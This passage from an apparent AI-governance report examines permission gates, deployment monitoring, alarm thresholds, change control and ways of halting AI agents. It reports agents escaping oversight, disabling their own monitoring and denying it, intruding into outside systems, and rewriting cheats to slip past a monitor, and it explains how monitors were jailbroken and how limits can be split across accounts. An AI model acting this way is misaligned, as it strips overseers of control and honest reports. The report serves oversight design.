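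Sending hard cases to a person works only if the person pays attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company put a clearly dangerous command in one prompt per session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had nothing at stake and Anthropic was promoting the automated gate, so careful staff might well do better. But the decline with repetition is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read requests that merit attention.

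### How harmful actions get past a gate

Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, then copies a confidential list of servers into the report file and runs the same upload command again. A gate that reads only the command cannot tell the two uploads apart. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) addresses this by labelling sensitive files and passing the label on with every copy. Its gate first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and applies the changes to the real one only if the rules allow what the command did. This also exposes actions hidden inside a script, which a gate would miss if it read only the command line.

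On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs that it could model and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Most of the wrong blocks involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. The perfect score on harmful runs may overstate Tether's accuracy, because the researchers refined their rules on traces from the same benchmarks. They also left out runs that used databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet follow. By their count, a person or a language model needs to inspect the content of 28% of the runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other. For example, rules about where data may go don't catch an agent that plants a flaw in code it is allowed to edit. Tracing every command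 also slowed the experiments.

On the same tasks, a later version of Anthropic's gate caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. The 9.7% is a share of whole runs, while Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of single calls. If errors are independent, a 0.4% error rate per call gives a run of 25 calls a chance of 1 − 0.996^25, or about 10%, of at least one wrong block.

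A gate that monitors only one agent can miss a violation that involves delegation. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its trading desk. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply may contain related information. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so only a gate that tracks both can detect the breach.

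The purchasing agent could cause a simpler problem by handing the €6,200 payment to a helper agent. The instruction looks like a user's order to the helper. Anthropic therefore checks a task when one agent hands it to another and again when the result comes back, although the second check only adds a warning. A stricter design would give the helper only a share of the purchasing agent's original permission, so that the agents together could not spend more than €5,000 without approval.

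Some actions never reach a permission check, as when OpenAI's agents escaped through the package store. People also turn the checks off, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

Gates can also fail. The four hand-written gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let a call through if their own code crashes, to avoid blocking legitimate work. When Claude Code runs unattended, it instead shuts the agent down after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. For payments, a crashed gate should block the payment, because a supplier can usually wait a day, but the company may never recover money sent to a thief.

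A correct permission can go out of date while the action is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested a gate for robots in 1,000 simulated trials, and the gate intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a permitted action, systems that checked only beforehand never detected the change. Adding continuous monitoring cut the share of robots that carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%.

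## Monitoring deployed systems and deciding when to raise the alarm

A gate judges one action at a time, but some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as the reason the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Someone who breaks an attack into fifty ordinary-looking coding questions, sent from several accounts, may pass every check. Finding that person requires collecting the records, connecting them and deciding when the pattern is suspicious enough to act on.

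### What each signal reveals

Providers hold most of the useful records. The retention periods below come from Ansari's survey of company documents and from pages that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for customers.

| Signal | What it reveals | Who holds it | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and reasoning counts | How much work a request took, and how much of it was reasoning | Provider; the customer gets a copy with each reply | As long as the request log |
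| Account identity | Who is paying, sometimes backed by identity documents | Provider or cloud platform | Depends on the company's privacy policy |
| Request traces | Which account sent which prompt, and the answer | Provider, sometimes also the cloud platform | OpenAI up to 30 days by default; Anthropic at least 30 for its most capable models; Google 90, or 60 for certain advanced models |
| Tool-call logs | What the agent tried to do | Provider, and the owner of the tool | Each holder sets its own period |
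| Region of service | Where the service admitted and routed a request | Cloud platform; for some Google services, the customer | The customer decides if it holds the log |
| Classifier scores | An automated estimate that content breaks a rule | Provider | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's abuse logs |
| Visible reasoning | The intermediate steps a model wrote down | Provider; customers may get the text, a summary or neither | As long as the request log, where the provider stores it |
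| Chip and power telemetry | How hard the machines are working | Data-centre operator | The operator decides |

Token counts are easy to collect, and they would include the extra inference that training-compute thresholds leave out. But a security team checking its own code and an attacker looking for flaws to exploit can use the same number of tokens. Ansari adds that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed limit goes out of date.

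Tool-call logs give a better idea of what an agent is doing, but several firms may hold parts of the record. If the agent calls an outside firm's tool, that firm decides how long to keep the data. If the agent works in one of OpenAI's hosted containers, OpenAI deletes the files when the container expires. Two companies may also log the same request. When a customer uses one of the most capable Claude models through Google's cloud, Google keeps the prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's practice.

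A public authority holds almost none of these records, so it depends on what companies report and what it can legally demand. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). An authority could read power meters without the provider's help, but a meter does not show what the chips are computing. An operator who spread the work over many small sites might not produce an unusual reading at any of them.

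A model's visible reasoning is probably the most informative signal for monitoring, but it may not remain so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. In METR's tests, which Charnock and colleagues cite, access to the reasoning raised monitors' average detection rate from 52% to 80%. But the written steps need not reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the reasoning text in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

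### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

These signals are part of Ansari's wider taxonomy of September 2026. It has six mechanisms for monitoring, seven for verifying the monitoring evidence and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
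| Technical basis in production | Token metering; reasoning and cache accounting; region tracking; account identity and tracing | Signed tool calls; evaluation reports; citations of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Access licensing; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; action permissions; sandboxes; off-switches |
| Two to three years away | Logs of which parts of a model a request activates | Evidence from protected hardware of which model ran | None |
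| Five to ten years away | None | Mathematical proofs of inference; hardware certificates for each output | None |
| Speculative | Energy and cost per request | None | None |

The top row contains fifteen mechanisms, and the only requirement for inclusion is that a major provider runs the underlying technology. Evaluation reports qualify even though no provider cryptographically signs its results and OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026. Most of the gaps are in proving that the records are true.

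The second rater's check of seven mechanisms adds little support. The second rater disagreed with Ansari on two of them, rating signed tool calls and visible reasoning one step less ready. If the second rater is right, the count falls from fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it.

The mechanisms also suit different authorities. Ansari considers token metering and account tracing central tools for a national regulator, which can order companies to use them. Region tracking is central only for a group of cooperating countries, because a single regulator cannot follow traffic across borders.

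### A million false alarms a day

Suppose that AI services handle a billion sessions a day and that one in a million is dangerous, which makes 1,000 dangerous sessions. A monitor that detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 990 true alerts and about a million false ones. If p is the share of sessions that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

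d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Here that is about one in a thousand. When p is this small, false alarms matter much more than missed cases. Perfect detection would add ten true alerts, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove half a million false ones. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days.

A second monitor can recheck everything the first one flags. The middle row below assumes the second monitor has the same error rates as the first and that their errors are independent. The last row assumes it clears only 90% of the false alarms, because both monitors tend to flag the same harmless sessions.

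| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent monitors | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| Two monitors with overlapping mistakes | 980 | 100,000 | 1% |

With two independent monitors, about 41 people could review every alert. But independence is hard to achieve, because both monitors may flag a novelist's murder scene as dangerous, and the same trick may get past both.

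The 99% detection rate is also optimistic if the opponent adapts. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor for training runs reliably detected about 90% of known cheats. Anthropic then let a model read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite detected cheats, and about 40% fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial, since a real cheater would not normally see the monitor's reasoning.

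Published results can look much better because their test cases contain so much misbehaviour. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1% of the test cases involved a rogue agent. A language model judge detected 95.4% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, so 60% of its alerts were real. A simpler monitor that matched fixed patterns wrongly flagged 78% of harmless cases, and only 9% of its alerts were real. The paper calls 8.1% a realistic rate, but it is far too high for a public service. If one session in a million were dangerous, the language model judge would raise about 59,000 false alarms for each real one.

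Companies already face this problem at a much smaller scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Once real failures became rare, a 1% false-alarm rate was enough to overwhelm the analysts. For critical cases, the company uses a panel of judges and stops at the first one that passes the output, so ordinary outputs rarely need more than one check. But one lenient judge can clear a real danger. If three independent judges each detect 99% of dangerous cases, all three will flag only 97% of them.

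Sorting alerts by fixed rules also helps, though perhaps less than one test suggests. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports that only about 2% of 10,453 findings, from 220 runs on invented company data, needed a person's attention. But roughly 10,000 of the findings came from one monitor that kept detecting the same fault, a component that treated every document as an invoice, and real alerts are unlikely to be so repetitive.

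False alarms build up over a long run, as they do with permission gates. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested five detectors that warn when incoming data changes. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced the false alarms, but often made the detectors miss more real changes.

Overall accuracy hides all of this, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9999% accurate in the example above. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate, separately for each kind of case.

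### Choosing a threshold

How much evidence an alarm needs depends on what happens next. If failing to act on a real danger costs M and acting on a false alarm costs F, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M).

If M is a thousand times F, the threshold is about 0.1%, which is roughly the share of the single monitor's alerts that are real. An alert from that monitor is therefore enough to justify a second automated check, which has almost no effect on the user. Suspending an account does more harm if the suspicion is wrong, so it needs stronger evidence, and calling the police needs stronger evidence still.

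OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025, when its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not inform the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) explained that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning". About eight months later, police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

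The monitor had worked, but OpenAI did not refer the account to the police because it fell short of the company's threshold for doing so. The ban was also incomplete, since the user had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would now refer the first account to the police. The new threshold may well be better, but one case cannot show this without knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

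A sensible threshold is little use if the alert gets lost or arrives too late. Charnock and colleagues point out that monitors often review an agent's work only after it has acted, and that later filters may discard a correct alert before anyone reads it. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its human-review stage and that it sometimes changes filters without checking how many real cases the new versions discard.

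### Reporting incidents and sharing alerts

Ansari draws on three older reporting systems. Banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions under rules that more than 200 jurisdictions have adopted. Authorities adjust the reporting thresholds over time. Drug regulators run their own databases of side effects, so they do not rely entirely on manufacturers. In aviation, incident reporting is separate from legal liability, and investigators are independent of both airlines and regulators.

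The aviation model addresses the most obvious reason for an AI company to keep quiet about an incident, that an honest report can become evidence against it. Charnock and colleagues mention a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But protection from liability does not help when a company has not noticed the incident. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models in misconfigured security tests had gained access to three organisations' systems, and these intrusions had initially gone undetected.

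Sharing alerts could help firms connect evidence of misuse. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the same attack for a week before they connected it. A user banned by one provider can also open an account with another. The Egmont Group, a network through which national financial intelligence units exchange information, is a partial model.

Sharing every alert, however, would spread a million false accusations a day in the example above, and a person wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to every company's systems. Firms would do better to start with technical evidence, such as a stolen credential, which the recipient can check against its own logs. Suspicions about a person should at least pass a second review before they are shared.

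### The privacy objection

People and companies give AI systems medical details, financial records and unpublished research. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR allow such monitoring in the detail that enforcement would require. False alarms strengthen the privacy objection, because a million of them a day could expose a million harmless sessions to strangers.

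The least intrusive option is aggregation, in which a provider gives a regulator totals by region or type of customer without sharing the conversations. Totals may show a sudden surge in use but seldom its purpose, so they are more useful for tracking trends than for investigating an attack.

Deleting records after a fixed period limits the damage from leaks, but it also hides slow patterns. About six weeks passed between OpenAI's first internal warning in May and the attack on Hugging Face. By the time of the attack, a log that covered only the last 30 days would have lost the records from around the time of the warning. Anthropic's 30-day policy allows longer storage for a safety investigation, but someone must become suspicious and open one before the records are deleted.

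Another response is to analyse the data where the customer keeps it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage that OpenAI's staff cannot decrypt, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards likewise lets customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that members of a financial-industry group that includes several of the largest US banks helped define its conditions, including when a human may look at the data.

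This arrangement suits an honest bank that worries about leaks. It is much weaker when the customer is the suspect, because OpenAI cannot read the flagged text unless the customer shares it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. But it promises advance written notice, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

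### Who should run the monitor

A company that runs its own monitor also chooses the threshold for raising an alarm, and a true alarm may lose it a customer or delay a product. Sawaf compares this to a football team refereeing its own match, and argues that AI needs outside judges who can examine a company's internal processes, as bank supervisors and drug regulators can.

Outside checks of AI monitors have already found serious gaps. Charnock and colleagues recount that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single setting disguised the source of an agent's traffic and made monitoring much less likely. A bug left calls made by subagents unmonitored. Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors had been warned about the attack.

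A company's own coverage figures can also be misleading, because a small unmonitored share can contain the most dangerous work. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic was unmonitored, but its reasoning monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The METR exercise also shows why outsiders need detailed access. METR called the flaw in the traffic setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose embedded assessors, independent evaluators who work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. They would test the monitors continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious concerns to the board, or to a government body if the company failed to act. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI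 have committed to hosting such assessors.

Companies may worry about trade secrets and cost. Having assessors work on company-managed computers and wait before joining a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on working for banks they have supervised. The cost can be considerable. In the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, the AI-assisted analysis alone used about $400,000 in computing credits.

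The larger weakness is that assessors still get access only by invitation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before publication, which would allow it to suppress the most important findings. Sawaf's objection applies fully to such an arrangement. Moving all monitoring outside the company would solve that problem but create another place from which private conversations could leak. It seems better to leave daily monitoring with the operator and give an outside body a legal right to plant test cases, inspect discarded alerts and warn an authority without the operator's consent.

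## Limits on scaling and self-modification

A company or regulator approves a system in a particular form and at a particular scale, both of which can change afterwards. The deployer may run a hundred times as many copies a month later, and an agent that writes code can alter the tools it uses. Unless the approval also limits these changes, it may soon cover a system that nobody has examined.

### How a running system scales

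A deployer with more chips can start more copies of a model, make each copy faster or let each one reason for longer. All three use the same supply of tokens, and a rough calculation gives an upper bound on that supply. For every token, a model performs about two operations per active parameter, meaning each weight that it uses for that token. At 100 billion active parameters, a token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second therefore produces at most

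4 × 10^14 / (2 × 10^11) = 2,000 tokens a second.

A thousand such chips produce 2 million tokens a second, enough for 40,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The same chips could run 4,000 agents at ten times the speed. The deployer could also keep the number and speed of agents fixed and let each agent spend a day on a problem instead of an hour, which gives it 24 times as many tokens to reason with.

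Real systems fall short of this bound, partly because of memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that long conversations fill a chip's fast memory and force operators to move data to slower storage. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures the load a system can sustain by replaying recorded coding sessions on it. It mainly reports how many agents the system can run at once per megawatt at an acceptable speed. That unit could be useful to inspectors, because they can check a site's power supply more easily than its token counts.

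According to *Data Insights*, a series from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold rise with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing capacity. Each unit of raw computing power therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start, so an unchanged cap on operations per second would have allowed that much more agent work.

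A cap on chips doesn't determine the number of agents either. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. These are projections from expected memory shipments, and slow data-center construction could delay when that many agents can run. But the two estimates differ by at least a factor of ten, so a chip limit meant to control the number of agents would also have to specify the model.

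### How customers can split work to avoid a limit

Suppose a customer wants to run all 40,000 agents from the example, and a rule stands in the way. The numbers below are invented.

| Limit | Example | How splitting defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 10,000 tokens a second per account | 200 accounts run 200 agents each |
| Cap on copies | 1,000 agents per customer | 40 shell companies run 1,000 each |
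| Cap on chips | 100 chips per deployment | The customer registers ten deployments, perhaps with different cloud companies |
| Approval threshold | Permission needed above 500 chips | Three deployments of about 333 chips each stay below it |

Ansari lists such queries from many false identities among the threats that a malicious user poses. This is the split-invoice problem on a larger scale, and the remedy is again a running total, now kept across accounts. To keep one, a provider must know who is behind each account. It can look for shared payment cards or nearly identical prompts, but if the customer divides the work between two providers, the providers would have to pool customer data to calculate the total.

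A cap on all the chips that serve a given model avoids the problem, because every account draws on the same pool. However, it restricts honest customers, and it depends on the provider to count its own chips correctly unless the chips enforce the cap.

Even a provider that obeys a restriction may use its chips for something else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore barely slowed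 training as a whole, though it still served its purpose if Astra was the main danger.

### Ways a system can change itself

"Self-modification" covers at least five kinds of change, and they leave different traces.

| What changes | Example | What undoing it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An agent starts a training job on records of its own work | Reloading the old weights |
| Scaffold or tools | It rewrites its prompt or writes a new email function | Restoring the old code and cancelling any credentials the new tool obtained |
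| Memory | It saves notes that later sessions read | Deleting the notes and any copies |
| Other agents | It starts helpers with instructions of its own | Finding and stopping every helper |
| A successor | It designs data or algorithms for the next model | Halting a separate project, since the running system is unchanged |

An inspector who compares a file of weights with the approved copy would detect only the first kind. Memory is particularly hard to regulate, because an agent that works for weeks needs to keep notes and cannot seek approval for each one. Memory can also arise without anyone designing it. The key material that some of OpenAI's agents left in the company's network worked as a memory for later agents.

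### Change control

Software companies already control changes to ordinary programs. For the bank's reporting agent, the process could work as follows.

1. The developer packages the weights, prompts, tool code and permissions as one version and signs it with a cryptographic key. The server refuses any package that doesn't match its signature. The agent may propose a change but cannot install it, provided that it has no access to the key.
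2. Staff run the old and new versions on the same past reports. They compare blocked requests and unusual tool calls as well as the quality of the reports.
3. The new version receives live requests but has no power to act on them, an arrangement called shadow deployment. It then handles perhaps 1% of the real work, and more if nothing goes wrong.
4. The old version stays ready, and the operator restores it if errors or refusals rise. This is a rollback. It has to cover the agent's memory too, and it cannot recall an email that the new version has already sent.
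5. The permission to operate names a version, so a changed system needs a new one. The new permission should also name who is responsible, because under EU law a firm that modifies a model heavily enough can take on the provider's duties.

A gate on individual actions cannot replace this process. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose new grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. The force stays below the hard limit, so a gate would allow every movement. But the update breaks the procedure for recovering from a failed grasp, which relied on the alignment check, and only a comparison with the old version would show this.

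Researchers tested a seven-stage version of change control on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The initial screening accepted all 18 good updates and blocked 18 of the 24 deliberately faulty ones. The other six fell just inside the thresholds, and the researchers relied on later stages to catch them.

They then ran six rounds of updates, repeated with 15 random seeds, and compared the full process with two alternatives.

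| After the final round | No updates | Every update installed at once | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large, but the paper's averages do not support its claim that change control keeps most of the benefit of updating. Installing every update raised success by 7.4 percentage points over installing none, while change control raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. Both figures are uncertain because the results varied widely between runs.

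Of the faults found in testing, 40% appeared only in shadow deployment. Tests in an isolated environment missed every fault in which a skill kept retrying under live timing. When researchers disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings, rollback restored a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts, which is a low success rate for a last resort. The rate would have dropped to an estimated 58.3% without a check, before installation, that the system could still recover from the new version's failures.

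In another experiment across three deployment settings, the process was strict enough to stop every faulty update, but it apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. The paper labels these rates "false accept", but a false accept rate would be zero if no faulty updates got through, and the paper's explanation better fits good updates being wrongly rejected.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large AI models. Qin and colleagues kept the robot's central agent fixed and updated one skill at a time. They acknowledge that a single model doing everything would have no separate skills to compare. The faulty updates also involved no deliberate attempt to look good in tests, which a capable model might make.

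### Where to draw the line on automated AI research

Change control does not cover work on a successor, because that work does not alter the running system. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, would prohibit AI self-improvement altogether. A runtime version of that ban would have to distinguish forbidden research from the engineering that agents now do routinely.

In mid-August, agents at OpenAI logged 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. In September, the company announced it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still chose the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

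Coding agents now need less help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Success also depends heavily on the type of work, and the rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

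In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest adding a ban on accelerating AI research to the specification that describes how a model should behave, and they see no technological hurdle to doing so. But such a rule constrains a model no more reliably than a prompt does, and the model would have to recognise AI research even when asked only to fix one unlabelled script.

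A gate outside the model could enforce a clearer line, if one exists. The table applies three candidates to difficult cases.

| What the agent does | No AI research | No changes to the system it runs on | No changes to its own controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the software that serves it | Allowed as engineering | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Watches a training run for faults | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
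| Invents a better training method for its successor | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Saves notes for later sessions | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Edits the code that monitors it, during a routine task | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |

OpenAI already uses agents to find and fix slowdowns in ChatGPT, in a system called the Performance Factory. This looks like maintenance, and banning it would be hard to justify. But if such a fix made the software 25% more efficient, the thousand chips in the earlier example could run 50,000 agents instead of 40,000. A cap on total output would therefore suit efficiency work better than a ban.

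A ban on AI research is too broad because it also covers watching a training run, which may be how a company discovers that a model is learning to cheat. Exempting safety research would help, but a developer could then describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. A ban on an agent changing the system it runs on is too narrow, since the agent could still design a much more capable successor.

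ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, including one that later denied doing so. A flat ban on agents changing their own monitors, permissions or logs fits this case best. Few legitimate tasks require such changes, and the operator can enforce the ban by denying agents write access to them. An agent assigned to maintain monitoring software would need an exception, with a person approving each change.

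Changes to an agent's own weights, scaffold and tools can go through change control. Work on a successor is harder to govern, and a rule is probably most practical at the point where the project needs a large training run. OpenAI intervened at such a point in July, when it shut down the container service that its training depended on, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A rule could require approval from someone outside the project before such a run starts. Requiring a person to approve every smaller step would achieve little. In October, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 of agent work a day at list prices, which is more output than anyone can read carefully.

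This does not cover discoveries that need little computing power, such as a better algorithm that an agent might find through a series of small experiments, none of which would require approval. Barnett and colleagues therefore also consider banning particular lines of algorithmic research and monitoring researchers' computers to enforce the bans, and they expect both to take significant effort. Companies would have a strong motive to relabel forbidden work. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would rather have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, than lose the most advanced coding agents.

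## Halting a running model or agent safely

When an agent crosses one of these limits, or review confirms a monitor's alarm, somebody has to intervene. Shutting the system down completely is the most drastic option and can itself cause harm. An agent stopped mid-task may leave behind an unrecorded payment or a helper agent that keeps running.

### From throttling to shutdown

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring measures graded by the severity and immediacy of the risk. These include throttling a system, restricting a single capability, suspending the system and shutting it down. Another part of the bill covers blocking a "use pattern". The bill does not mention revoking an agent's credentials for outside services, which is often the quickest way to make an agent harmless.

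| Measure | Example | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Cut an account from 10,000 tokens a second to 100 | The same work, more slowly |
| Block a pattern of use | Refuse every request to change a supplier's bank details | All other work, including the same agent's |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel the agent's access to the company's bank | The model and the agent's program, without that access |
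| Suspend | Pause the agent and keep its memory | Other agents, and jobs already handed to other services |
| Shut down | Stop serving the model to everyone | Copies on other people's machines |

Throttling gives staff time to investigate, but it does little to prevent harm that takes only one short action, such as a large payment. The bill also lists moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, much as Anthropic pointed Fable's users to Opus 4.8.

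A pause is easy to reverse, so it needs less evidence than a shutdown. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In June, its on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have left plenty of time to respond, but the company made this estimate itself, with hindsight.

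Some products already let operators choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of access the product controls.

### Six places to stop an agent

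Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt an agentic system, and argues that halting it at any single site leaves part of it running.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What keeps running or remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider | Ends new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools | Deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route |
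| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | Ends the loop that drives the agent | The model, for everyone else; the program may also start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Ends answers to all requests | The program, with its tool calls already under way |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processing capacity | Work on other chips |
| Power supply | Utility or data center | Cuts electricity to the equipment | Effects outside the building; logs may be damaged |

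The distinction between the model and its servers matters little for a halt, since the provider controls both and stopping either one stops the model from answering. The distinction between the model and the agent's program is more important. If the provider cuts off the model, the program can call another provider's model, as long as its developer has allowed for this. If the deployer shuts down the program, an order it has already sent to a warehouse still goes ahead.

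Cutting a data center's grid power may not stop the models running there. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, warns in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that cutting off computing power would also halt more legitimate work as institutions come to depend more on AI.

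The July attack exposed the channel through which agents communicate as another site, and Perez acknowledges that it is missing from the list. OpenAI's agents communicated through the package store, which was part of neither the model nor any single agent's program.

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead arrange the options by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level allows narrow or broad interventions. At the network level, an operator can block one internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, intervention can target a single chip or an entire data center. A victim can often act only at the network, which is not one of Perez's six sites. Hugging Face could cut its attackers' network access even though it controlled neither their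 model nor their servers.

The CSET guide also matches the measure to the incident. Restricting access to the model or blocking the customer's harness may be enough against a malicious customer of a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination. Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to verify the result. Hugging Face had to act in July without knowing where the attack originated.

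### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

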